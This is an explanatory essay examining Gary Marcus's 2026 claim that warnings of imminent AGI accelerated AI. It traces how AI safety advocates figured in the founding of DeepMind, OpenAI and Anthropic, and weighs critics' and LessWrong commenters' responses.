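# Gary Marcus's argument that warnings of imminent AGI sped up AI

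## What Marcus argued in March 2026

People who warn that artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe mostly want companies to develop it more slowly, or to stop. Critics have suspected for some years that the warnings work the other way, since a technology that might end the world also sounds like one worth owning. In March 2026 the American cognitive scientist Gary Marcus turned that suspicion into a short, angry essay. As Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, put it, the people who shouted loudest that AGI was near had wanted to slow AI down and "instead have only accelerated it". (An own goal, in football, is a ball that a player puts into their own side's net.)

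Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across the full range of intellectual work. Writers differ on how capable AI must be to qualify, and Marcus sets a high standard. He has mocked the idea that matching an average person who is drunk, or distracted by a phone, would be enough, and he thinks talk of AGI risk becomes relevant only once machines can outcompete human scientists and technologists. Superintelligence means AI far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A timeline is a forecast of when AGI or some other stated level of AI will arrive, and Marcus is annoyed by timelines of two or three years. Frontier companies build the most capable models and include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

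### Marcus and the people he calls doomers

Marcus is a professor emeritus of psychology and neural science at New York University. He founded a machine-learning company, Geometric Intelligence, which Uber bought in 2016. Since the 1990s he has criticized neural networks, the systems behind today's AI, and he thinks they need to be combined with older methods that manipulate explicit symbols. Most of his public writing is now about large language models (LLMs), which learn by predicting text and are the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude.

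The journalist Casey Newton once associated Marcus with the view that superintelligence may never come and that LLMs are a passing Silicon Valley folly. In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, Marcus replied that he had always expected AGI, just not soon. He called LLMs "wildly overrated" but already dangerous, since a system that gets facts wrong can still produce propaganda, discriminate against job applicants or pick a military target. He wrote that he would bet a lot, but not the entire species, on LLM progress tapering off. He argued that even a 5 percent chance that he was wrong was reason to start preparing at once, because a global treaty tends to take a decade. The same reasoning explains the note at the end of the March 2026 essay, where he says he is no doomer, asks society to work much harder on AI safety, and adds that even 10 to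 20 years is "not a lot".

Marcus mostly fears what people will do with AI. In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* (March 2023), he separated the danger of superintelligent machines beyond human control from the danger of mediocre AI, by which he meant unreliable systems that huge numbers of people use and that have access to the world's other software. He argued that access matters more than intelligence, since a single idiot with the nuclear codes could in principle destroy the world. That June he told the news agency AFP that extinction did not much concern him, at least for the moment, but that poor control over AI systems did (*Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*, Hürriyet Daily News). In *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically* (July 2025), he put the chance of human extinction, or "p(doom)", at about 3 percent, up sharply in a month. He raised it because of Elon Musk, whom he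 described as powerful, impulsive and barely in control of his own company's AI. Marcus asked for regulation, legal liability, audits and international treaties.

Much of that could come from the people he attacks. "Doomer" is a loose word for someone who thinks AI may well wipe out humanity. Ben Landau-Taylor, who made an earlier version of Marcus's argument in *the failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*, noted that opponents coined the word and that many of the people it refers to find it somewhat offensive, though some use it for lack of a better one. "AI safety advocates" is a neutral name for people and groups who campaign or do research to prevent catastrophe from AI. Much of their concern developed in two overlapping communities: the rationalists, who study how to reason more accurately, and the effective altruists, who try to use evidence and argument to work out how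 to do the most good.

The title of the March essay limits its target to doomers who say that AGI is nigh, which leaves out people who think AI is very dangerous but forty years off. Marcus does not keep to that limit, though. His examples of doomer publicity in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), from September, included "the Pause letter" and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's bestseller on superintelligence, which did not forecast AGI within a few years.

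That letter is awkward for Marcus because he signed it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, published it in March 2023 and asked AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for six months. A colleague asked Marcus whether the letter would create unjustified fears of imminent AGI. Marcus reported the question at the time and answered that his view of LLMs had not changed, that current systems were risky enough, and that criticizing people for worrying about the wrong risk helped nobody. So he had heard the main point of his 2026 argument three years earlier and still thought the warning worth giving. He may have changed his mind since. But it is hard to separate the signers who warn soberly from those who feed the hype, because investors and officials read the same letter.

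### The argument step by step

Marcus had written much of the case in the summer of 2025, in a long draft that he never published. Its working title was something like "doomers' own goal", and it turned on a post by Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Marcus called the post absurd. He allowed that it might not represent all doomers and said it was typical of what he had heard from many. The essay of March 2026 is shorter and looser than an academic argument would be, with the reasoning scattered among quotations and asides. In order, it goes like this:

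1. **The forecasts were far off the mark.** Marcus thought that timelines of two to three years did not "pass the sniff test", and his 2025 draft backed this with a long list of things LLMs did badly.
2. **The forecasters looked independent.** The doomers were nominally separate from the big technology companies and had a lot of pull in Washington. Marcus leaves the implication unstated, but it is presumably that their word could carry further than a sales pitch.
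3. **Their warnings worked as free publicity.** To say that LLMs would change the world, and soon, was to say what the companies wanted investors and customers to believe.
4. **Companies and government believed in the prize.** Firms that gave lip service to safety became tremendously wealthy on a promise of AGI that they had not kept. The White House came to think that LLMs were critical to the survival of the nation.
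5. **Government then reached for the technology.** Officials tried to take it by force and began to use it in war. Because LLMs are unreliable, Marcus feared that this could escalate a war by accident and cost thousands or even millions of lives.
6. **Present harms got too little attention.** Cybercrime, misinformation and nonconsensual deepfake pornography lost out to melodrama, and so did forecasters with calmer predictions.
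7. **A true alarm may fail.** If AGI does arrive later, people who have heard the cry of wolf too often may not listen.

Marcus asserts most of these links without documenting them. He names no investor who put in money because of a warning, and no official who cited one. He hedges the link to the Pentagon, writing that Pete Hegseth, who runs it, was so aggressive "perhaps in part because of the hype". He is just as careful in the sentence that comes closest to a test of the argument, where he writes that if the loudest doomers had not oversold generative AI, "we might not be here", or there might have been more time to prepare. That is reasonable for a newsletter written on the day of the news, but the evidence has to come from elsewhere.

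Marcus could be wrong about LLMs and still be right that the warnings sped up AI, because a warning can persuade investors whether it is true or false. If short timelines prove roughly right, he loses his charge that the forecasts were oversold and his worry that false alarms will lead people to ignore later warnings, but his charge of acceleration is unaffected. This matters because his 2025 account of what LLMs cannot do has quickly become dated. In November 2026 a researcher at Anthropic used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and a computer proof checker confirmed the result.

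Marcus's argument doesn't require anyone to have acted in bad faith. He grants in his subtitle that the intentions were mostly good, unlike people who treat talk of extinction as a sales trick. Scott Alexander, a blogger popular with rationalists, answered that cruder charge in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, in which over half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or some similarly permanent loss of control over the future. He added that the heads of AI companies had been giving the same warnings before they had companies.

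Marcus could accept both points. The survey slightly supports his argument, since a warning from a professor with nothing to sell is better publicity than one from a chief executive. But if half of a large sample of researchers hold such views, then "uncritical acceptance of hype", his phrase for what went wrong, poorly describes where the worry comes from, which weakens his argument a little. However, the figures concern how dangerous AI might be, and he mainly objects to predictions of when AGI will arrive.

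A commenter on the essay called this pattern "criti-hype", meaning criticism that spreads the seller's claims by taking them at face value. Marcus did not use the term in the essay, but it fits what he describes.

### What Marcus took from Casey Mock

Marcus returned to his old draft because of a quarrel between the Pentagon and Anthropic over the limits the company wanted on military uses of Claude. On 2 March 2026 Casey Mock, who writes the newsletter *Tomorrow's Mess*, published an essay about the quarrel called "Pete Hegseth Got His Happy Meal". New Savanna's *The unexpected consequences of Doomer propaganda* (2026), a blog post published the next day, includes long extracts from Mock's essay.

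Mock compares Hegseth to a six-year-old who sees a McDonald's commercial for the newest Happy Meal toy at every break and is then driven past a McDonald's. The commercials stand for most of a decade in which rationalists and effective altruists insisted that AI was the most consequential technology in human history. Mock argues that it made no difference whether they said AI would end civilization or save it, because either way they were telling officials that whoever controlled it would control the future.

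Alongside the analogy, Mock argues that once policymakers and journalists had accepted that AI would decide the course of history, it became hard to make the case for treating it as a normal technology under normal rules. His example is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. Effective altruist groups supported the bill, which he says put theoretical future harms ahead of harms that people suffer today. Mock also argues that rationalists expect powerful people to understand their own interests and pursue them predictably, and that they leave out bad faith, impulse, ideology and petty rivalry. He says they spent years asking what an AI might do against its makers' wishes, but apparently never considered what the people now running the US government would do with a technology they had heard described as decisive.

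Marcus quoted Mock at length on the failed forecasts and on the rationalists' blind spot, but left out the Happy Meal and the point about normal technology. He added that the warnings had been free advertising for the LLM companies, that wealth had followed, and that putting unreliable systems into weapons was dangerous. Most important for this report, he also argued that the doomers had left everyone with less time.

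Mock and Marcus do not quite agree about who did the warning. Mock counts Anthropic among the advertisers, arguing that it came out of the rationalist and effective altruist world and still uses its language. Marcus stresses that the doomers were independent of the industry, though he qualifies this with the word "nominally". If largely the same people gave the warnings and sold the technology, the warnings look less like outside publicity and more like part of how the companies came about. The warnings would then have sped up AI in a different way, which would need different evidence to establish.

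Two parts of Mock's explanation are also in tension. He writes that something like this quarrel was always going to happen, and that the reason was the safety community's narrative, not Hegseth or the current administration. Yet a few lines later his explanation relies on Washington being run by impulsive people with contempt for institutional restraint. If those traits were the main cause, another administration might have heard the same decade of warnings and written a safety rule. The analogy to a child who wants a toy because of the commercials also obscures a simpler possibility, that a defense department may want software that reads documents and writes code because it has a lot of both to do.

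### Three claims in one essay

Marcus opens the March essay by stating that the doomers accelerated AI. He then writes at length about governments and war. At the end, he writes that the "single biggest consequence" of the doomers' campaign was to make the companies far more powerful than they deserve to be. When he restated the claim in September, he again said that the net effect of doomer talk was to make the companies richer and more powerful. Someone could accept any one of these claims and reject the others.

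In the strict sense, acceleration means that AI abilities appeared earlier than they would have without the warnings. Supporting this claim requires showing that the warnings brought forward something progress depended on, such as money for chips or researchers who would otherwise have worked on something else.

**The companies became richer and more powerful.** A firm can gain wealth and influence without AI arriving any sooner. Investors may bid up its shares, or move their money to it from a rival that would have done the same research. Its wealth speeds up AI only if it spends the money on whatever was holding progress back. Marcus also has reasons to dislike the concentration of power that would hold even if the warnings had not affected the timing.

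**Governments misused unreliable AI.** When an army buys an existing model and uses it badly, people may die, but this doesn't make the next model arrive sooner. It could even delay it, because a government that fights with a leading developer takes up its managers' time and may frighten off its customers. In this part of the essay, Marcus uses "acceleration" to mean the acceleration of war.

Marcus's view of LLMs makes the first claim harder for him to make than for his opponents. In 2023 he sided with the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who called LLMs an "off-ramp" on the road to AGI. If that is right, extra billions for LLMs bring better LLMs sooner but do little for AGI. They might even delay it by drawing money and talent away from the other approaches he thinks AGI will need. Marcus made a similar complaint in his reply to Newton, where he repeated the linguist Emily Bender's remark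 that enthusiasm for LLMs had sucked the oxygen from the rest of the room. To be consistent, he should say that the doomers accelerated LLMs and their harms, and leave open how they affected the date of AGI. People who think LLMs lead to AGI, as many of the doomers do, have more reason than Marcus to be alarmed by his argument.

### Four questions and a sum

Marcus is one of several writers to make the general charge. Salon (2024) published a version in June, which claimed that doomers had done more to speed up AGI than the people who openly want it fast. Demonstrating such an effect, rather than telling a plausible story about it, requires detail about particular decisions, such as a founder starting a company, a fund buying shares, or an official signing an order. Four questions apply to each decision.

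A warning cannot have caused a decision that was made before it. Even if the warning came first, that proves little by itself, and the order depends on when one thinks the warnings began. Mock dates the safety community's narrative back at least three years, and a comment inserted in the quotation on New Savanna says it began much, much longer ago. The longer the warnings had gone on before the investment came, the more likely it is that something else, such as a product people wanted to use, set off the rush.

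The best evidence that a warning sped up AI is a founder or official naming it as their reason for acting, preferably in private or before there was any advantage in saying so. But people cite noble reasons for things they wanted to do anyway, so a citation can mislead. They also absorb ideas without remembering the source, so a warning may have influenced someone who never cites it. The part of the message they took up matters too, because an investor who repeats that AI will soon do most office work may have heard it from a doomer or from the company selling the software.

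Marcus's argument is most open to challenge on whether the same people would have acted anyway, without the warnings. The blog try·st·imu·li raises this objection against Émile Torres, a philosopher who also blames doomers for the AI race. It accepts Torres's account of who influenced whom, but says the critics forgot to consider a world without doomers. The idea of AGI was widespread decades before there were doomers, mostly as a promise of progress, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, later the best known of them, started out believing in that promise. Without the warnings, people with the same ambition might have raised the same money, with fewer people asking about safety.

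Marcus concedes something similar in passing when he writes, about the race with China, that both countries will have their own LLMs "no matter what". If that holds for whole countries, the warnings can have changed only the timing. But building data centers takes more than an old and popular idea, and a particular introduction or investment could still have changed the date.

*Did the act speed AI itself?* A decision can pass the other three tests and fail this one. Suppose a minister reads a warning, cites it, and sets up an office that would not otherwise exist. The office might buy chips for a national laboratory, or it might test models before release and hold some of them back. Both are state interest in AI, but the first would speed AI up and the second would slow it down.

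That last possibility is why no single case can settle the matter. The warnings had some effects that slowed AI and others that sped it up, and the claim that they accelerated it is a claim about the balance:

*net delay = months gained through caution and rules − months lost through new money, talent and state interest*

A positive result means that the warnings delayed AI, and a negative one means that they sped it up, as Marcus argues.

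In a hypothetical example, a warning persuades one company to test a model for three extra months and a legislature to pass a rule that delays developers by another two. The same warning excites investors, who pay for a data center that opens eight months earlier than it otherwise would have. The five months of delay are outweighed by the eight months of speedup, so AI arrives three months sooner. Now suppose a popular chatbot would have excited the same investors anyway, and the data center would have opened only two months later without the warning. The warning then delays AI by three months overall. Everything anyone could observe is the same in both cases, including the tests, the rule and the opening date, so whether the warning sped up AI depends on a guess about what the investors would have done without it.

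In practice, the months can't simply be added up. If the company runs its three months of tests while it is still waiting for the data center, the tests delay nothing. Similarly, getting a billion dollars early speeds up very little when the chip factories have already sold everything they can make.

The sum also leaves out how people use the time. When Marcus regrets the loss of "more time to prepare", he assumes that people would have used the extra time to prepare, but the warnings are one reason anyone is preparing at all. AGI in 2035 with hardly anybody working on how to control it could be a worse prospect than AGI in 2033 with thousands of people on the problem. But Marcus wrote in September that none of the safety work doomers had paid for had produced a demonstrated, working solution to the core problem. If he is right about that, people in the example lost two years without getting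 any closer to controlling AGI.

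## The part AI safety advocates played in founding the leading AI companies

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all had close early ties to the people Marcus calls doomers. AI safety advocates introduced founders to investors, put in money themselves, and supplied some of the reasons founders gave for starting the companies. Most of this happened before 2023, at a time when few people outside the field had heard of AGI and one introduction could still matter a great deal. If the warnings changed anyone's decision, the change should be easiest to find in the founding of these companies.

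Eliezer Yudkowsky appears in nearly every account of this history. TIME (2023) described him as a decision theorist who attended neither high school nor college and had spent more than two decades warning that powerful AI could kill all of humanity. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and in 2009 the blog LessWrong, which drew many rationalists. Hagey (2025) writes in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* that Yudkowsky was an enthusiast in his early years and wanted to hasten "the singularity", the moment when machines overtake human intelligence and begin to improve themselves.

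### DeepMind's first investors

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build general AI. Their first investor was Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, who also gave money to Yudkowsky's institute. Landau-Taylor writes in *the failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers* that Thiel met DeepMind's founder at one of the institute's events. The event was the Singularity Summit, the institute's regular conference, where Hassabis and Legg got the chance to pitch their company. Alton, in *The end is nigh*, also says Yudkowsky had a part in the introduction to Thiel. Another early investor was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, whom Landau-Taylor considers the most important rationalist donor.

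Safety advocates helped DeepMind get its first money, at a time when very few investors would listen to a pitch about AGI. It is less clear whether they helped start the company, because Hassabis and Legg already had a company to pitch. Hagey writes that Yudkowsky inspired one of DeepMind's co-founders, but if that happened while Yudkowsky was still enthusiastic about AGI, it's odd to blame his warnings.

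Thiel's motives don't fit the argument neatly either. He had complained for years that technology was stagnating, and Hagey traces Altman's later interest in "hard tech", including AI, partly to that complaint. An investor who thinks progress has stalled has good reason to back an ambitious AI company, whether or not he fears extinction. After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's money came from a company the advocates had not helped build.

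### OpenAI and the fear of Google

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investment firm Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk to say he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first", and he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". Musk replied two hours later that this was "probably worth a conversation". The exchange is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which compiles messages that came out through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI or that the company published in reply.

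Altman starts with a safety advocate's question and, a few lines later, has a plan to build AI. This is good evidence for Marcus's side, because Altman wrote it in private, before there was a company to promote. It also shows how the warning could backfire. Someone who believes that AI is dangerous will campaign against it if they think it can be stopped, but may decide to build it first if they think it can't.

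A month later Altman sent Musk a fuller plan. He wanted to start with seven to ten people and proposed a five-member governing group of Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and himself. He wrote that safety would be "a first-class requirement". The two had also been discussing a public letter on regulation, and Altman now proposed to hold it back until the project was under way, because he thought more people would support it then. Musk agreed to everything.

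Musk helped found OpenAI mostly because he worried about Google, and DeepMind in particular. In February 2016 he wrote to OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes another message, in which Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, recalled Musk's worry that DeepMind's Demis Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship". In April 2016, when a journalist asked him about Mark Zuckerberg calling his fears "hysterical", Musk drafted a reply saying that no single company or person should control AI and ending with "That is why we created OpenAI."

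Ten years later, Musk told a more colorful version in court. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* that Musk testified OpenAI existed because Larry Page had called him, in a 2015 conversation, a "specieist", meaning someone who favors humans over digital forms of life. Musk was seeking more than $150 billion and had an obvious interest in presenting OpenAI as a charity with a noble purpose. OpenAI's lawyers attributed his lawsuit to resentment over losing a power struggle. The jury found against him in May 2026, but Goldman (2026) noted in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that it didn't reach the merits of his complaint, so the verdict doesn't settle whose history is right. The 2016 emails are better evidence than the testimony, and they broadly agree with it.

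Landau-Taylor connects OpenAI's founding to a conference that the Future of Life Institute held in January 2015, saying that Musk and Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety there and that both co-founded OpenAI within the year. Yudkowsky bitterly makes the same connection. In a remark collected by Quotewise, he recalled a conference about what to do about the looming risk of AI disaster, and said that it produced OpenAI, "basically the worst possible way of doing anything". He thought the founders had misunderstood the problem, fearing that a secretive elite would get hold of AI when the trouble was that nobody knew how to build it safely.

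The dates fit, since Altman wrote to Musk four months after the conference. But Altman has said that he was telling people in 2014 that he wanted to start an AGI effort. He recalled that the idea was then so far out of the mainstream that people were afraid to talk to him (Fortune, 2025). If he has the year right, the conference can't have given him the idea. The conference may have mattered more for Musk, who brought the money and the fame, and for Sutskever, who brought the scientific reputation.

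On 3 February 2023, Altman posted that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had got many in the field interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when the subject was barely respectable, and had been "critical in the decision to start openai". Smoking Robot (2023), a newsletter that reprinted the post, took it as a jab at a critic who had recently blamed Altman and his peers for humanity's coming extinction. It may well have been, since the claim would sting Yudkowsky. Later that month, Altman posted a selfie with him, which suggests they were not on very bad terms.

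Altman's statement crediting Yudkowsky could be true even though it was a jab, and Altman is the best witness to his own decision. But he didn't mention Yudkowsky in his 2015 emails to Musk, and he made the statement more than seven years later, when he had nothing to lose by crediting a critic. The safest conclusion seems to be that Yudkowsky helped Altman see AGI as possible and that Google then gave him a reason to hurry. Hagey also gives some credit to Thiel, who had talked with Altman about DeepMind's progress.

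### The uses of a good cause

The founders adopted some of the caution as well as the ambition. In a November 2015 email that OpenAI has since published, Altman proposed a bylaw requiring the board's consent before the release of any technology that might compromise "the safety of humanity". He also wanted the researchers' employment contracts to refer to the bylaw.

Some safety advocates objected to OpenAI from the start. Within a week of the launch, a post on Scott Alexander's blog warned that the plan to share AI research openly could give dangerous systems to careless people. Someone sent the post to Musk, who forwarded it to his colleagues. Sutskever answered that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short term "for recruitment purposes", but that it would make sense to be less open as AI got closer, and Musk agreed.

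OpenAI most needed to recruit researchers, and the cause may have helped with that more than anyone's money did. The emails show that OpenAI first offered its founding researchers $175,000 a year. Of the people OpenAI wanted, Facebook was paying one $800,000 and had verbally offered another about $1.25 million, while Google was paying a third $165,000 in cash plus $600,000 in stock. In its draft announcement, OpenAI admitted that its pay was low compared with what others would offer, and said the founders hoped that the goal and the structure would matter more to the best people. On launch day, when Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make OpenAI's staff "massive counteroffers", he told Musk that they weren't worried, because DeepMind didn't have "do the right thing" on its side.

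Altman was reporting to a donor, and he raised salaries by $100,000 the next day, so idealism wasn't the only thing attracting recruits. But people seem to have turned down large sums to join, and the mission of protecting humanity from a badly run AGI project was part of the appeal. Without the warnings, OpenAI would have needed a different recruiting pitch, though "AI for everyone" might have worked nearly as well.

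The best-known payment from safety advocates to OpenAI came too late to help found it and probably didn't speed it up by much. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a large funder associated with effective altruism, gave OpenAI $30 million. Musk had insisted that OpenAI announce a $1 billion funding commitment at its launch, because he thought $100 million would sound "hopeless" beside Google and Facebook. Much of the billion never arrived as such, but Musk alone gave at least $38 million. In September 2016 Microsoft offered OpenAI $60 million of computing for $10 million, a discount bigger than the Open Philanthropy grant.

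Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI bought a seat on the board, which went to Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky later defended the decision in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He agreed that faster progress in AI leaves less time to prepare, and called that a bad thing, but he thought that OpenAI had set some valuable precedents and that the grant was largely about having a say in its early decisions. That is a reasonable bet if the influence lasts. Helen Toner, a former employee of Karnofsky's, took over the seat and joined the attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. Altman was back within days, so whatever influence the grant had bought wasn't enough when the advocates tried to use it.

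### Anthropic's split from OpenAI

In 2021 Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic. Landau-Taylor writes that they justified the move with rationalist ideas about alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their makers intend. He adds that Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei and once shared a home with Dario, and that Karnofsky gave up his OpenAI board seat because of the conflict of interest.

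Anthropic soon received $500 million from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. FTX's chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, was the second-largest donor to effective altruism until his arrest for fraud in 2022. The investment was nearly seventeen times what Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI, and it went to a young company with little to sell. Tallinn and Moskovitz also invested early. Of the funding described here, FTX's investment is the most likely to have sped up AI, because it could pay for the computing that large models need. But FTX was buying a stake, and an investor unconcerned about AI catastrophe could in principle have bought the same one.

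Anthropic's founders were already building some of the world's most capable models at OpenAI, and would presumably have continued if they had stayed. By leaving, they turned one team into two competitors, which may have made both move faster, but they also set up a company whose staff cared more about safety than most. Their departure can be seen as speeding up AI or as the best available way to slow it down from inside. The founders would choose the second view, which isn't absurd, but it looks a lot like Altman's reasoning in May 2015 that someone other than Google had to build advanced AI, with OpenAI now in Google's place.

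Landau-Taylor says that prominent doomers have since expressed regret for helping to launch the leading AI companies. Alexander Berger, then one of Open Philanthropy's two chief executives, relayed the scientist Michael Nielsen's suggestion that one of the biggest effects of effective altruists' concern about AI had been the creation of DeepMind and OpenAI. Berger didn't endorse this, but he said he hadn't seen effective altruists grapple with it much.

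### Landau-Taylor's version of the argument

Landau-Taylor accuses the doomers of "a series of own goals" in his essay *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*. *Palladium* magazine published it on 31 January 2025, more than a year before Marcus published his essay. Landau-Taylor works at the research firm Bismarck Analysis and knew the people involved. In a comment on the essay's LessWrong post, he wrote that he had belonged to the site's community from 2012 to about 2016 and had organized a lot of its activities.

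Marcus says that in 2013, as the campaign to raise awareness of AGI was taking off, he asked two leading rationalists, one of them the head of MIRI, why they expected it to help. He suggested that it could just as well inspire people to speed up the research. Both already knew this as the "arms race" argument and agreed it was entirely plausible that the campaign would make things worse. He says neither argued that the benefits would outweigh the risk or seemed very interested in the question.

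This account relies on Landau-Taylor's memory of private conversations twelve years earlier, and the other two people might remember them differently. A LessWrong commenter gave it some indirect support, writing that the same worry had once kept them from posting about AI, and that they might not have accomplished much but at least "didn't help OpenAI happen". So people in the movement did see the danger in advance. Landau-Taylor admits that he got part of it wrong. He had imagined a contest with foreign projects, like the space race, but the contest turned out to be a commercial one between American companies.

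Besides the funding, he says the movement built a pipeline that found, inspired and sometimes trained a substantial share of the top researchers at the leading companies. From 2015, effective altruist leaders invited the heads of those companies to speak and recruit at their conferences. This continued until 2022, when prominent doomers began to criticize the companies in public, and he says it has never fully stopped. He gives no numbers for the pipeline, though they would be useful because talent may have mattered more than money. Sutskever told Musk in 2016 that powerful ideas come from top people, and that big computing clusters are well worth having but play a smaller part.

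Landau-Taylor thought advocates were now telling government officials what they had once told entrepreneurs, that superintelligence is achievable and supremely powerful. He expected the same result. A government that believed them would pay for military research, as he says the US government has done with every important new technology for a century, rather than regulate AI to a halt. He predicted that rationalists from Berkeley would end up in military laboratories, "mouthing platitudes" about safety.

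Landau-Taylor and Marcus largely agree up to this point, but they disagree about whether acceleration did any harm. Marcus regrets the lost time. Landau-Taylor doubts that the time was worth much because he thinks American institutions are in decline. He thinks Eisenhower's administration would have managed a world-changing technology better than Obama's, and Obama's better than Biden's. If he became convinced that AGI was coming during the current decline, he would want it sooner. He thinks advocates who want society to handle AGI well should work on making institutions more competent generally. In his view, the doomers failed at what they were trying to do, but their failure may not have harmed anyone else.

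They also disagree about which part of the message was dangerous. Marcus blames forecasts of imminent AGI, while Landau-Taylor blames the idea that superintelligence can be built and would be almost all-powerful. Landau-Taylor doesn't believe the forecasts either, and says nobody has a sound argument for any date. But he notes that the sharpest doomers, including Yudkowsky, never committed to short timelines. He compares them with the apostles, who said that Christ might return any day, while their followers were sure they would see it.

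The founding documents support him on this. Altman's first email to Musk gives no date for AGI. Musk did think AGI might be near. In February 2016 he put the chance that DeepMind would create "a deep mind" within two or three years at probably more than 10 percent, though maybe not above 50. But OpenAI already existed, and he was using the figure to urge his colleagues to recruit faster. Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, replied the same day that they couldn't build AI yet because they lacked key ideas, and listed several unsolved problems, including language. He had joined without thinking that AGI was near. He seems to have been motivated by the belief that AGI would come eventually, which Marcus has always shared.

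### What people on LessWrong made of it

Ben Pace, who posted Landau-Taylor's essay to LessWrong, called it the best sociological account he had seen of the past decade's efforts to reduce the risk from AI, though he disagreed with many parts of it. Others thought it was very poor. One commenter who respected Landau-Taylor called the passage on forecasting among the worst things Landau-Taylor had written.

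In the top reply in the discussion of *the failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*, a commenter said the essay was wrong about why people want delay. Most of them want time for technical research on alignment, not for governments to improve, and technical progress tends to accumulate whatever happens to institutions. This is a good objection, and the essay offers little against it because it barely discusses the research. The commenter was nonetheless pessimistic about solving the open problems even with a hundred years of work. Another commenter was more hopeful and pointed out how little anyone had tried, guessing that all the money spent on safety research and AI governance in twenty years came to less than one year's budget at CERN, the European physics laboratory (about €1.2 billion).

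Several people objected that doomers are not a single movement with a shared plan. One wrote that as more people realized what AI may do, their reactions would inevitably be diverse and somewhat incoherent. This objection is fair to the people concerned, many of whom had no involvement with an AI company, but it is a weaker defense against the charge that their warnings sped up AI. People who warn about AI for different reasons can excite an investor just as well as an organized campaign can.

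Another commenter said that most policy groups weren't trying to pause AI. They usually wanted transparency, more safety research, the groundwork for international agreements, and slower AI development in China. If so, Landau-Taylor was attacking a plan that few of them held. But the last aim somewhat supports his case, because a group that asks officials to hold China back is asking them to think of AI as a contest.

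A PauseAI organizer complained that he had described the group's proposal without attending its open meetings or spending much time on its website. The organizer said the purpose of a pause would be "the coordination we get along the way". An international treaty needs a public that understands AI and governments that can act on what the public wants, and a society with both would handle AI better with or without a treaty.

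Some readers agreed with Marcus about government. One said they had made exactly the same argument in reply to Max Tegmark. Another found nothing new in it, because concern about military uses was why the community had mostly stayed away from government until two or three years before. That reader found it tragic that an informed outsider could give such a reasonable account of how things were going.

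A third reader thought that avoiding the generals had been the mistake. Of the community's beliefs ten years earlier, the belief in staying away was the one they most wished it hadn't held. They argued that soldiers and officials are used to thinking about adversaries, while Silicon Valley has a culture of moving fast and breaking things, and more of its clever people think it would be fine for machines to replace humans. If this is right, the advocates avoided the generals for fear of an arms race, took their message to entrepreneurs instead, and ended up with an arms race between companies. But the reader admitted that it wasn't obvious that talking to the generals would have gone better.

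A commenter also argued that a worried government might help safety more than capabilities, even if it increased spending on both. The commenter put spending on AI safety at about $0.1 billion a year and spending on making AI more capable at $200 billion. A government could easily multiply the first figure by a hundred, but it could hardly do that to the second, which was already comparable to a good part of the US military budget. This argument assumes that the government would spend on safety at all, which Landau-Taylor denies.

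### A world without these companies

Landau-Taylor asks rhetorically who has accelerated AI more than the doomers, but the question has some good answers. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, then at the University of Toronto, won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a neural network trained on graphics chips made for video games. That result set off the rush into deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. In 2017 Google researchers working on translation published the transformer, the design behind today's LLMs. Neither advance depended on warnings about extinction. Chips were also getting cheaper and faster throughout this period, largely because people wanted better graphics.

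The pay offers in OpenAI's emails also suggest that the field was already booming. Companies offered researchers a million dollars a year because they had seen that deep learning could sort photographs, understand speech and choose advertisements, not because of a blog about rationality. Some of those offers were counteroffers to OpenAI, so the new company pushed the bidding up a little, but Google and Facebook had started it.

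AGI really was unfashionable as a stated goal in 2014, if Altman remembers correctly. The most that the founding history seems to establish for Marcus and Landau-Taylor is that a small group of people kept this ambition alive when respectable researchers found it embarrassing, and passed it to founders who could pay for it. How much that sped up AI depends on whether progress required the ambition. Ordinary commercial work on search, translation and chatbots might have led to general systems by small steps, each of which paid for itself. But if someone had to spend a fortune on one very large, very general model before any product justified it, then it mattered a lot that OpenAI wanted AGI.

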